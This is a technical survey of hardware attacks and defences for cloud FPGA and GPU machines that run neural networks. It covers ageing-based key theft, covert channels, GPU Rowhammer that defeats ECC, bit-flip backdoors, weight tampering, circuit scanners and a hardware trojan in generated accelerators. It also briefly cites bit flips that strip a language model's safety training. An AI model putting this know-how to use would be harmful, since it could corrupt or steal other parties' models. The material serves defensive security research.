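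Logic gates contain two kinds of transistor. A constant 0 wears one kind, which slows signals that rise from 0 to 1. A constant 1 wears the other kind, which slows signals that fall from 1 to 0. An attacker can compare the two delays along a wire:

Δ = falling delay − rising delay

Holding a 1 for a long time should increase Δ, and holding a 0 should reduce it. When the value changes, the transistors partly recover and Δ drifts back.

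*Pentimento* (Drewes, Weng and colleagues, 2024) measured this with time-to-digital converters connected to the routes that the victim's data had used. On a new board kept at 60 °C for 200 hours, Δ changed by 10 or 11 picoseconds on routes with a delay of 10,000 picoseconds. On Amazon's older F1 chips, 24 hours of use changed it by only 0.5 to 1.5 picoseconds, or about one part in 10,000. Shorter routes, which contain fewer transistors, changed less.

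The researchers considered two attacks. In one, the victim is a company that publishes a ready-made design on Amazon's marketplace, which hides the design's contents from customers. The attacker rents the design, measures the wires, runs the design for a day and measures them again. In the other, the attacker rents an FPGA that another customer has just given up and can observe only the wires' recovery.

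To test both, Drewes and colleagues ran an AES accelerator with a random key for 24 hours on eight F1 FPGAs. They restarted each machine, which triggered Amazon's wiping procedure, and then took measurements for another 24 hours with the key wires set to 0.

Using measurements from both days, the researchers recovered a full 128-bit key on five of the eight FPGAs. Their first guesses had one to five wrong bits, which they found in under a second by changing the least certain bits and testing each new key on a known message.

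The measurements taken after the wipe were enough on their own to identify more than 90% of the bits correctly, but not to recover the key. On most FPGAs, seven bits were wrong, including at least one that had looked certain. Even with the best result, finding the key would have taken about 2⁶² trial encryptions. The experiment therefore shows a complete theft from the publisher of a rented design, but only a partial leak from a previous customer.

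The attacker also has to know where the victim's wires run, which is realistic if the design is public. To attack a previous customer, the attacker must get the same FPGA soon after the customer releases it. Drewes and colleagues suggest renting all the available FPGAs in the region just before that happens. The researchers often reached the limit of Amazon's F1 supply themselves, so an attacker might not need to rent many.

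Drewes and colleagues name neural network weights as a possible target but did not try to recover any. In most accelerators, weights would be harder to recover than a key, because a wire that carries a different weight every few nanoseconds does not age towards a single value. Weights are also stored in memory cells, but the researchers ruled out attacking the cells in lookup tables because on-chip sensors cannot measure such small effects. The most exposed accelerators are probably those with weights built into the circuit as constants.

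Even then, an attacker who guessed each bit with 90% accuracy would get all eight bits of a weight right only 43% of the time, assuming independent errors. Users' inputs change too often to leave a useful trace. A fixed key that decrypts the model might be a better target, because the attacker could check one key more easily than millions of weights.

An earlier version by Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023), also called *Pentimento*, proposes inverting sensitive values periodically, for example every hour, so that neither 0 nor 1 dominates. A customer could also erase the design and keep paying for the FPGA while it recovers. The provider could hold back returned FPGAs for days or weeks, but that would leave expensive hardware idle.

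### Traffic between the cards and the server

PCIe is the standard high-speed link between a server and its add-in cards. FICS Research's *FaaS* explains that sharing a card through software slows it down, so FPGA clouds generally give a customer's virtual machine direct access to the card. No other customer uses the card, but other customers' data may travel over part of the same PCIe link.

An Amazon F1 server holds eight FPGAs, four attached to each of its two processors. Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer, in *Cross-VM Information Leaks in FPGA-Accelerated Cloud Environments* (2021), found that heavy traffic from one FPGA slowed transfers to the other three on the same processor. An attacker can therefore infer when a neighbour is busy by repeatedly sending data to their own FPGA and measuring the speed. The attack needs no suspicious circuit, since the researchers used an unmodified example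 design supplied by Amazon.

They first used the effect as a covert channel, in which two cooperating parties communicate secretly. The sender flooded the link to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0. Any two of the four FPGAs could exchange 200 bits a second without errors, and the best pair reached 2,000 with 97% accuracy. Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer, in *Cross-VM Covert- and Side-Channel Attacks in Cloud FPGAs* (2022), raised the rate to 20,000 bits a second with 99% accuracy.

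At that speed, a cooperating sender could transmit an uncompressed 224-by-224-pixel colour picture in about a minute. But an attacker spying on an uncooperative victim sees only how much data crosses the link.

In the 2021 experiments, the victim ran DeepField, a commercial program that increases video resolution with neural networks. The attacker could see when each conversion began and ended. Videos with a higher resolution or frame rate took longer to convert, so the attacker could also infer something about both. The measurements did not reveal the pictures or the network's weights.

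DeepField moves a lot of data, which makes it easier to observe than many inference services. An F1 card has 64 GiB of onboard memory, so an accelerator could load its weights once and afterwards transfer only inputs and results. An attacker might then learn when requests arrive and how large they are. When Giechaskiel and colleagues monitored F1 machines for several hours, other customers' activity usually slowed the researchers' transfers by less than 50 megabytes a second, compared with more than 800 for the researchers' own deliberate signals.

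PCIe traffic may also help an attacker identify what a neighbour is running. In *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud*, Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023) identified the type of a neighbouring accelerator with about 90% accuracy when the attacker knew all the candidates, and about 80% when some were unfamiliar. They ran their experiments on Intel's DevCloud and assumed that the attacker and victim shared one FPGA, so the results may not carry over to separate cards.

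Contention is a more direct threat to availability. On F1, an attacker could slow a neighbour's data transfers and the loading of new circuits onto its FPGA. Pairs of customers also shared a solid-state drive, and heavy use by one cut the other's read speed from over 800 megabytes a second to less than 50. An inference service that loads models from this drive would start more slowly, but its predictions would still be correct.

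### Leakage through a common power supply

Separate FPGA boards have their own voltage regulators but may draw power from the same supply unit. *C3APSULe*, by Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, describes a covert channel between two such boards. The sender switched ring oscillators on and off, which slightly changed the voltage from the supply unit. The receiver detected the change through the speed of its own oscillators, but it first had to switch on more oscillators to increase the load on its board's regulator, which otherwise smoothed out the change.

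Accuracy reached 100% in some configurations, but Giechaskiel and colleagues, in their later PCIe work, put the channel's speed below 10 bits a second. Even at 10 bits a second, the same colour picture would take about 33 hours to send. Heavy work on a processor or GPU also produced a detectable signal, so an attacker might learn that a neighbouring accelerator is busy. Reading individual pixels or weights this way looks unrealistic, since an accelerator performs millions of multiplications in the time an attacker takes to receive one bit.

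### Finding a particular FPGA

An attacker has to recognise the victim's FPGA to exploit ageing, and has to find a card in the same server as the victim's to exploit PCIe traffic. Amazon hides the chips' built-in identification numbers, but customers can still measure physical differences between cards.

One way to identify a card is by how its memory loses data. The attacker fills the memory with known data and then loads a circuit without a memory controller, which stops the refresh. Some cells lose their values sooner than others, and their pattern can distinguish the card from others. *PhasePrint* (2025) instead fingerprints cloud FPGAs by deliberately causing timing faults while they run.

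Memory decay also depends on temperature, and cards in one server tend to warm and cool together. In their 2021 study, Giechaskiel and colleagues tracked 24 F1 FPGAs in three servers for 24 hours. By comparing changes in decay, they matched all but one FPGA to another in the same server, an accuracy of 96%. A tenant can find neighbours on the same processor much faster through PCIe contention. When the researchers rented ten single-FPGA machines, they often found a complete group of four within minutes.

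These methods reveal location only. They make other attacks more practical, but they do not expose a model or its inputs.

### Provider responses and Amazon's newer machines

Amazon promised to erase the FPGA's state at the end of an F1 rental and to keep the internals of marketplace designs hidden. Drewes and colleagues told Amazon about the ageing attack in July 2022 and Xilinx in August. Giechaskiel and colleagues also shared their PCIe findings with Amazon's security team. FICS Research has announced plans for a common way to disclose vulnerabilities in rented FPGA services, which would help customers follow such cases.

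All the Amazon measurements above come from F1, so they do not establish how vulnerable F2 is. F2 uses chips from the same UltraScale+ family, and their transistors should age in much the same way. The effect might even be stronger while F2's chips are new, because the new laboratory board changed much more than the older F1 chips did. The PCIe results are harder to apply to F2, since they depend on how Amazon connects the cards and divides the link's capacity.

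On F1, a customer could avoid sharing a server with other customers by renting the eight-FPGA size, which took up the whole server. This prevented contention from other customers' FPGAs but did not stop the next customer from measuring the transistors.

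## Altering model weights in the memory of GPU servers

A customer who rents time on a GPU can run an ordinary program that reads the same part of memory over and over. On some memory chips, this is enough to change data stored nearby, possibly including the weights of another customer's neural network. The customer cannot use the sensors and power-wasting circuits behind the FPGA attacks, because they cannot load circuits onto a GPU.

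### How repeated reads change nearby data

GPU memory stores data as electric charge in rows of cells. To read one cell, the chip has to open the whole row, and each opening makes the neighbouring rows leak a little charge. This is normally harmless because the memory controller regularly refreshes every row. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation graphics cards, it does so every 32 milliseconds.

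If a program opens one row of memory thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to read as the wrong value. The next refresh writes that wrong value back, so the error remains until a program rewrites the data. Researchers first described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. An attacker can use it to change a victim's data without accessing that data directly. Software can keep two customers' addresses separate, but it usually does not control whose rows are next to each other on the chip.

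Newer memory chips are designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. They can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers can overwhelm the tracking by accessing decoy rows.

A flipped bit in GPU memory can last as long as the service keeps the model loaded, whereas a wrong weight in the Deep-Dup attack on FPGAs lasted only until the accelerator fetched it again.

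### Why the position of the bit matters

Many networks store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent and ten hold a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14 (01110 in binary) and a fraction of 0. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.5005, which will almost never affect a prediction. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes 01110 to 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Any sum that includes this weight is likely to be meaningless, and the error spreads to later layers.

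Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 2, so the first bit of their exponent is 0. The attacker therefore needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a bit flip. A single flip changes the stored number by at most 128, for example from 3 to −125, so an attacker may need several flips to do as much damage as one flip in a floating-point weight.

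Researchers first explored these attacks in ordinary CPU memory. Hong, Frigo and colleagues studied how bit flips affect neural networks in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), and Yao, Rakin and Fan used a chain of chosen flips in *DeepHammer* (2020). DeepSteal later used the same memory errors to infer weights instead of changing them.

### The first attack on GPU memory

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in an Nvidia GPU's memory with Rowhammer. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. They tested four of its memory banks, which are groups of rows, for 30 hours each and found only eight bits that flipped.

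In one demonstration, the attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker influenced where the victim's weights were stored so that one of them occupied a memory cell prone to bit flips. Flipping one bit in that weight's exponent reduced the accuracy of each of five ImageNet classifiers to below 1%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 labels.

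The small number of flips made the attack unreliable. Only one of a weight's 16 bits is the first bit of the exponent, and the attacker can't shift the weight by a few bits to line that bit up with a weak cell. If flips are equally likely in every position, eight of them give only about a 40% chance that at least one hits a first exponent bit, and that bit must also flip in the right direction.

The A6000 supports error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that can correct a limited number of errors. ECC would have corrected all eight flips because no two were close together. It takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and can slow inference by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. Nvidia confirmed the problem and recommended turning ECC on.

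### From one flipped bit to control of the server

Three papers made public in April 2026 describe attacks on the GPU's page tables instead of the model's weights. A page table records which physical memory each program may use. If a flipped bit changes an entry so that it points to another part of the page table, the attacker can edit that part and gain access to all the GPU's memory.

This is much more powerful than flipping a bit in a weight. The attacker can read every weight on the card or replace any of them with a chosen value, and no longer needs a weak memory cell where the target weight is stored. *GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrates data theft and hidden changes to programs running on the GPU.

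A page table entry can also point to the server's main memory, which lets the attacker try to take over the whole machine. Servers can limit this with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. Hu, Brown and colleagues (*GDDRHammer*) and Wan, Guo and colleagues (*GeForge*) took control of the host with the IOMMU off. *GPUBreach* did so with it on, and calls for reconsidering how much Nvidia's driver trusts the GPU.

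GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the demonstration ended with a root shell, which gives unrestricted control of the host. ECC stopped all three attacks because they produced too few flips for several to fall close together.

### How GPUThor defeated error correction

The earlier GPU attacks spent as much effort on decoy rows as on the rows next to the target. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to concentrate on the rows next to the target without triggering the chip's defence. With ECC off, this produced far more flips:

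| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

GPUThor extrapolates its rates from four banks per card, which together hold a quarter to half a gigabyte. Blacksmith, one of the strongest attacks on CPU memory, reached about 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte.

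At these rates, several flips sometimes occur in the same small block of data. The A6000 appears to protect each 16 bytes with one extra byte, and the result depends on how many bits in the block are wrong:

- **One wrong bit:** ECC corrects it, and programs continue normally.
- **Two wrong bits:** ECC detects the error but cannot correct it. The GPU stops every program and needs a reset.
- **Three wrong bits:** The error can look like a single wrong bit somewhere else in the block. ECC then "corrects" a bit that was right, leaving four wrong bits and no warning.

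With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 blocks with two bit flips each and two blocks with three. When they turned ECC on for the A6000 and retested four banks, they got 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently made worse.

An attacker could use the detected errors to repeatedly take a service offline. The errors occurred about once an hour, and if each reset takes 18 minutes, the card would be unavailable about five and a half hours a day. After nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card also reported itself as eligible for replacement.

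Press reports disagree on which cards gave the attacker root access with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says all four did, while The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) names only the A6000. The researchers' conference paper supports The Hacker News. The researchers tested only the A6000 with ECC on, because they owned that card and had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them enable ECC. With ECC off, the takeover worked on all four cards and took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes.

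The takeover with ECC on also took much longer to prepare. The attacker spent about four days finding suitable groups of weak cells, but the final stage took less than two minutes. Lin and colleagues used the silent error to gain root access even with the IOMMU on.

The attack could also use the detected errors, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after finding one and the attack program needed less than 1 millisecond to change the host's memory. This version worked only with the IOMMU off, and it assumed that the attacker had already learned an important memory address through a side channel.

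ECC still offers good protection against direct changes to a particular weight. The A6000 tests produced only one silent error in four banks, and an attacker would need one exactly where the target weight is stored. Attacking the page tables avoids this problem, because a single usable error there can give access to every weight.

### Backdoors fitted to one memory chip

An operator would quickly notice an image classifier with 0.1% accuracy. A backdoor is harder to detect because the network behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern added to a picture. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, express the attacker's aim as two conditions:

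f(x, w) = y

f(x + δ, w) = t

Here f is the network, x is a picture, w is the set of altered weights, y is the correct label, δ is the trigger, and t is the label the attacker wants.

Earlier attacks first calculated which bits to flip and then had to find memory cells where those flips were possible. For ResNet-20, TBT needed 84 bit flips and the later ProFlip needed 12. *OneFlip* (2025) reduced the number to one, in a floating-point weight.

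Flipping even one chosen bit can be difficult because weak cells are rare and their locations differ from chip to chip. Repeatedly opening a row can also flip bits in other weak cells nearby, and one unwanted flip in a weight's exponent may ruin the network.

ROBBIN starts with the chip. The attacker maps the cells that flip reliably and records whether each goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The method then looks for a way to place the model's data in memory so that these flips create a backdoor. It gives each bit of the model a score for how much flipping it would help. For the lower seven bits of an 8-bit weight, the score is:

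score = |gradient| × 2^position

The gradient relates to the attacker's chosen label. Bit positions run from 0 to 6, so a flip in position 6 counts 64 times as much as one in position 0 of the same weight. For floating-point weights, the method gives exponent bits much more importance than fraction bits.

For each 4-kilobyte page of the model, ROBBIN adds up the scores of all the flips that each available memory page would cause. It then tests the most promising placements, typically 20, by applying every expected flip to a copy of the network. It keeps a placement only if the backdoor works more often and accuracy on normal pictures stays above a chosen minimum.

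Roy and colleagues tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using three DDR4 memory chips. The trigger worked close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. These networks usually score above 90% on CIFAR-10, so an operator who regularly tested the service might notice the change.

The attacker needs a copy of the model, an account on the victim's machine, time to map its memory and some control over where the model is stored. These conditions are most plausible for a service that uses a public model and stays on the same machine for a long time.

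DDR4 is CPU memory, and Roy and colleagues did not test the attack on GPUs. Errors in CPU memory may still affect a GPU service, because a server normally loads weights into main memory before copying them to the GPU. With GPUThor's much higher flip rates, an attacker would have many more cells to choose from in a similar attack on a GPU, but only if ECC were off, because ECC would correct nearly all of the flips.

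Language models may also be vulnerable to small changes. *PrisonBreak* (2025), by Coalson, Woo and colleagues, describes making models ignore their safety training with at most 25 chosen bit flips.

### Changing weights with privileged access

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated what an attacker could do after gaining control of a server's software or firmware. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with Nvidia.

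何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that changing the weights of a running model raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

These results are more worrying than a sudden loss of accuracy because the answers remain fluent and believable. But the demonstration assumed the attacker already had powerful access. According to Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a "sufficiently privileged component" can change the weights after the normal checks have finished. Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest route is through the host's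 operating system or drivers.

The demonstration does not depend on Rowhammer or any other physical effect, although news reports called it a hardware attack. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder who had taken over the host by ordinary hacking, could make the same changes. Eclypsium sells products that check servers for this kind of tampering, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

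According to 何, Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong memory access protections can block them. This is reasonable if the protections are on and the attacker cannot disable them. GPU confidential computing is designed to keep out even the host's operator, and repeated checksums of the weights could reveal changes made after loading.

An attacker could in principle use memory errors, as in GPUThor, to gain the root access that Eclypsium assumed, and then edit the model. Each step looks feasible on an A6000, but neither demonstration combined the two.

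### Which commercial services are exposed

GPUThor worked on four GPUs, all workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation. Some cloud providers rent them out, but large commercial AI models usually run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. *GPUHammer* (2025) found no bit flips in an A100's HBM, and Lin and colleagues found none in an A30's.

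The type of memory does not fully explain the difference. Lin and colleagues also found no flips on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR6. They suspect the chips' built-in defences differ. They tested only 1 GB on each of these cards, and a different attack might work where theirs failed. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues studied Rowhammer in HBM2 chips in 2023, so HBM is not automatically safe.

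According to the paper, an A100's ECC would not prevent the takeover if an attacker could cause three flips in one protected block, but the researchers have not caused such flips on that GPU. The Next Web relays a broader claim that the takeover could still work on an A100. Newer GPUs such as the H100 also have error correction inside the memory chips, which probably hides single flips but could fail when several bits are wrong.

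The attacker must also be able to run code on the GPU. Goodin (2026), in *new rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running nvidia gpus*, writes that cloud users often share expensive GPUs, with dozens of users on one card. Many chatbot users also share a GPU, but they can send only text or other inputs and cannot directly control which memory rows the program opens.

Customers who run their own programs are a more realistic threat, but it is unclear how often unrelated customers share a GPU this way. Google lets workloads time-share a GPU, but those workloads may all belong to one customer.

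Renting a whole GPU would prevent another tenant from flipping bits in its memory, but a malicious program on the same machine could still attack it. GPUThor's takeover with ECC on started from such a program, running without administrator rights. A customer who rents a complete virtual machine usually has administrator rights inside it already, so gaining them would achieve little, and reaching other customers would also require breaking out of the virtual machine. The greatest risk is probably to services that run several people's code under one operating system, and to companies that run downloaded code beside a valuable model.

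Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs, according to The Next Web. The GPUThor researchers go further and advise against sharing a GPU between customers who do not trust each other. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, but Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors.

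Cloud customers cannot always follow this advice themselves. The researchers could not turn on ECC for their rented cards, and they notified the cards' provider, as well as Google, Microsoft and AWS. A more complete solution would require new memory hardware that corrects more errors or counts how often a program opens each row, so it would not help owners of existing cards.

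## Inspecting circuits and limiting electrical disturbance

A cloud provider can inspect a customer's circuit before loading it onto an FPGA, and can monitor the chip's voltage and power while the circuit runs. Providers have reason to do both even if customers never share a chip. La, Pham and colleagues crashed Amazon F1 machines, with Amazon's permission, by loading circuits that drew too much power (*Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures*, 2021). A crashed FPGA took at least 52 minutes to become available again. The researchers estimate that the downtime cost Amazon about nine times what the attacker paid in rent.

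### What Amazon checks

Amazon requires customers to upload a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and connections, instead of a finished bitstream. Amazon checks the netlist and generates the bitstream itself, so customers cannot edit a bitstream by hand to create short circuits, which the normal design software would never produce.

The main rule against electrical attacks bans combinational loops. These are paths that lead from a logic gate's output back to its input without passing through a flip-flop, as in a ring oscillator. Accelerators normally have flip-flops between steps, so the ban barely restricts honest customers.

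To enforce it, Amazon relies on the chip manufacturer's design software. According to La and colleagues, the 2019 version had more than 5,000 rules for serious errors, only three of which covered combinational loops. The manufacturer wrote the rules mainly to catch designers' mistakes. La and colleagues found nine kinds of suspicious circuit that passed the software's checks. Some had loops through components that the rules did not cover, such as latches, which are storage elements that let a signal straight through while open. Others wasted power in a different way.

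Inspection also works only if the circuit does not change afterwards. *Silicon Heist* (Klix, Hahn et al., 2026), a study of F1 and F2, found that an ordinary customer's design could access an internal interface that rewrites parts of the FPGA. A customer could pass inspection with a harmless circuit and then replace it with one that Amazon would have rejected. By the same route, an attacker could reach the chip's permanent security settings and use them to lock Amazon out of its own hardware. Rejecting designs that contain this interface should close the gap without new chips.

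### Scanning for known structures

Researchers often compare more thorough scanners to antivirus software. Gnad and colleagues built the first such scanner, and Krautter and colleagues later updated it. On a Lattice FPGA, the updated version detected every harmful circuit known at the time, according to *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020).

*FPGADefender* (2020) introduced a scanner for the UltraScale+ chips that Amazon uses. It reconstructs the netlist from a bitstream and looks for:

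- loops through any component, including latches and multiplier blocks
- single signals that control an unusually large number of components, which could switch on a power-wasting circuit all at once
- connections to forbidden parts of the chip, or wires close enough to a neighbour's to pick up crosstalk
- short circuits
- logic whose output changes many times in one clock cycle.

The scanner gives each design a set of scores, and the provider decides how high a score to tolerate.

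The original program was too slow for data-centre chips. After 30 hours, it had not finished scanning a design that filled an F1 chip, while La and colleagues' rewritten version took 90 seconds. Their extra rules for the manufacturer's software caught every oscillator they had tested on Amazon's machines. They give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many honest customers a provider would turn away.

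### Ordinary circuits that draw too much current

A scanner looks for known structures, but the harm comes from the current a circuit draws. The power that a circuit uses for switching follows a simple relationship:

switching power ∝ activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Activity is how often a circuit's signals change per clock cycle, and it can be high even in a circuit without loops. One example is the shift register, a chain of flip-flops that passes bits along and is common in legitimate designs. According to the Chaos Computer Club's conference talk description, *How to render cloud FPGAs useless*, large shift registers could draw over a kilowatt, about ten times F1's limit.

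Switching activity also depends on input data that the scanner does not have. Xilinx's power estimator assumes by default that a signal changes in 12.5% of clock cycles. If a customer later supplied data that made every signal change in every cycle, the switching power would be eight times the estimate. Xu and colleagues exploited this difference between ordinary and specially chosen inputs when they turned a neural network into a power-wasting circuit.

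Clock gating poses a similar problem because it is a normal way to save power. Boutros and colleagues warn that a customer could accidentally disturb a neighbour when restarting a large idle area. A provider that rejected all such designs would penalise customers for saving energy.

### Classifiers and unfamiliar attacks

Researchers have trained classifiers on examples of harmless and hostile circuits instead of writing rules by hand. *Security of FPGA as a Service for Reconfigurable Systems* describes one that converts each bitstream into an image and classifies it with a neural network. The classifier caught 97.08% of the hostile bitstreams and wrongly flagged 4.29% of the harmless ones. If one submission in 1,000 were hostile, a provider would get about 44 false alarms for every attack it caught.

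*MaliGNNoma* (Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) instead represents the netlist as a graph, with points for signals and operations and lines showing which depend on which. A graph neural network repeatedly combines information about each point and its neighbours, then labels the whole circuit. A second program highlights the part of the circuit that most influenced the label, so that an engineer can review it.

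The classifier got 113 of 115 designs right. It flagged one harmless encryption circuit and missed one oscillator built from latches. Alrahis and colleagues did not run FPGADefender, but they calculate that it would get 66.9% right at best, assuming it would catch all 30 oscillator designs and miss all 38 attacks built from encryption circuits.

The classifier was tested on one design at a time after being trained on all the others. The training data therefore still included close relatives of nearly every attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new kind of attack.

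Nassar, Krautter and colleagues tested this in *Meta-Scanner* with a classifier that uses five numbers and ignores the circuit's connections. The numbers are the estimated power, how much of the region the design occupies, and three measures of repetition in the bitstream. An array of oscillators repeats one small block thousands of times, while an attack built from encryption circuits tends to have a high estimated power.

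The classifier was 97.9% accurate on 475 designs when its training data included examples of every attack type. Nassar and colleagues then removed all examples of one basic design at a time. The classifier still recognised most attacks that resembled the remaining examples, such as one encryption circuit after training on another. But it missed most attacks built from latches, memory blocks or a Reed-Solomon encoder (a circuit for error-correcting codes) when it had no examples of that type. The provider can retrain the classifier in about two minutes, but only after discovering the new attack.

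Inspecting each customer's circuit separately also misses attacks that combine several circuits. In one test by Nassar and colleagues, two weakened circuits in different regions together crashed the board within 60 microseconds.

### Inspection and secrecy

A provider must be able to read a circuit to scan it. Amazon lets customers encrypt the netlists they upload, but La and colleagues point out that the provider could break this protection, so customers still have to trust Amazon with their designs. If an accelerator has weights built into its circuits, the netlist reveals those too.

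Submitting a bitstream instead offers a little more privacy because it is harder to read. However, Alrahis and colleagues note that people can reverse-engineer bitstreams, and scanners such as FPGADefender do this. Properly encrypted bitstreams look like random data, so scanners cannot inspect them.

A customer who wants to hide a valuable accelerator design from the provider asks for the same secrecy an attacker would want. One proposed compromise is for a trusted third party, or a protected program that both sides can verify, to inspect the circuit and report only whether it passed. The provider would then have to trust the inspector to keep up with new attacks.

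### Reacting while a circuit runs

On F1, Amazon's monitoring issued a warning when an FPGA drew about 85 watts and stopped the customer's clock at about 105 watts. The chip was set to shut down at 125 °C. Stopping the clock works only on circuits that use it. La and colleagues' oscillators ran without it, and the machine froze at about 134 watts.

A power cap is a poor defence against faults induced in a neighbour's neural network, because the chip's built-in sensors take a reading every 5 microseconds, while a hostile circuit can reach full power in nanoseconds. In Rakin and colleagues' attack, each burst lasted at most 50 nanoseconds and the next came at least 600 nanoseconds later. The power-wasting circuit was on for less than 8% of the time, so its average power was far below its peak. Most of the bursts would also have fallen between sensor readings.

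A provider could spread faster delay sensors across the chip and use the pattern of voltage drops to find the source. It would then have to stop the responsible tenant. LoopBreaker, a method described by Nassar and colleagues, quickly reconfigures the tenant's wiring to disconnect its circuits. It needs no new chips, but the provider has to choose the tenant before the attack starts. Choosing one during the attack takes hundreds of microseconds, which is too slow for almost all the attacks they tested.

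| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| LoopBreaker disconnects a tenant chosen in advance | About 1.5 microseconds |
| Delay sensors locate an attacker | 9.9–21 microseconds |
| Circuit based on AES crashes the board | 12 microseconds |
| Circuit based on SHA, a hash function, crashes it | 34 microseconds |
| Circuit based on DES, an older cipher, crashes it | 90 microseconds |
| Circuit based on a Reed-Solomon encoder crashes it | 167 microseconds |

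The crash times are for the smallest circuit of each type that crashed a ZCU102 board. Larger ones would work faster.

Nassar and colleagues propose using Meta-Scanner to choose in advance which tenant to disconnect. The provider bans high-risk designs, places low-risk ones anywhere and allows at most one medium-risk design on each chip. If the voltage drops suddenly, LoopBreaker disconnects the medium-risk design.

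The medium-risk group includes harmless designs that use a lot of the chip. A large accelerator for neural network inference would probably fall into this group, so two companies with such accelerators could not share an FPGA. That would remove some of the savings that make sharing attractive.

Even a fast cut-off would not prevent every wrong prediction. It could stop attacks that need many voltage drops, such as Luo and colleagues' attack, which used 4,500 during one layer. But duplicating a single package of weights was enough to ruin MobileNetV2, and such an attack would do its damage before the provider could react.

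### Noise, distance and separate supplies

An active fence is meant to hide a tenant's activity from a neighbour's sensor. The provider fills the space between the two with circuits that draw a varying current, usually ring oscillators, which customers are not allowed to use. Ahmed and colleagues describe placing these circuits either arbitrarily or by rules of thumb.

Attackers can average out random noise, but if a fence triples the noise, they need about nine times as many traces to get the same result. The fence therefore gives more protection to an image the accelerator processes once than to a key that stays in use for months.

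The fence's current also has to vary unpredictably, since Moini and colleagues got clearer images after switching on 50,000 oscillators elsewhere on a board. Fences work on existing chips, but they take up logic and constantly use power. They do not prevent faults, because the extra current slightly lowers the shared voltage.

Physical separation also works on existing chips, though it leaves some space unused. In Boutros and colleagues' tests, an attacker needed about 75% of its oscillators to cause faults at rated clock speeds when the circuits had separate regions, compared with about 50% when the design software could mix them. On chips with several dies, a provider could give each tenant its own die, but Moini and colleagues still recovered a recognisable signal across dies.

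Boutros and colleagues suggest dividing future FPGAs into several voltage islands, regions with separate power networks on the chip, so that a voltage drop in one would not affect a victim in another. They have not built or tested such a chip, and existing FPGAs could not adopt the change. The islands might still share a supply on the circuit board or in the server, which could carry a weaker signal between them, as a shared supply did between separate boards in C3APSULe.

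Providers could also install stronger power supplies and cooling. La and colleagues rate this the most expensive option and consider it unrealistic against circuits that could draw kilowatts.

### Trojans in the customer's own accelerator

None of these measures would reliably catch a circuit that uses a normal amount of power but produces wrong results. A customer may load one unknowingly, because many companies buy accelerators or use software to generate them. For example, FINN, which was used to generate the accelerators in several of the power attacks, automatically turns a trained neural network into an FPGA circuit.

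*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes a hardware trojan that an attacker inserts during this process. The attacker might be a dishonest employee or someone who has tampered with the software that the customer downloads, and does not need the customer's training data or model. The trojan leaves the weights unchanged. It sits in the accelerator's final layer, which calculates a score for each possible label, and alters the scores just before the accelerator picks the highest.

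A counter activates the trojan, either on every fifth input (periodic mode) or on the fifth input and all later ones (persistent mode). In either mode, the trojan can raise the score for class 3, lower it, or swap the scores of two classes, which makes six configurations.

Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut tested all six on a PYNQ-Z1 board, using a small fully connected network for MNIST digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images.

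| Change to scores | When it acts | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 92.96% | 84.19% |
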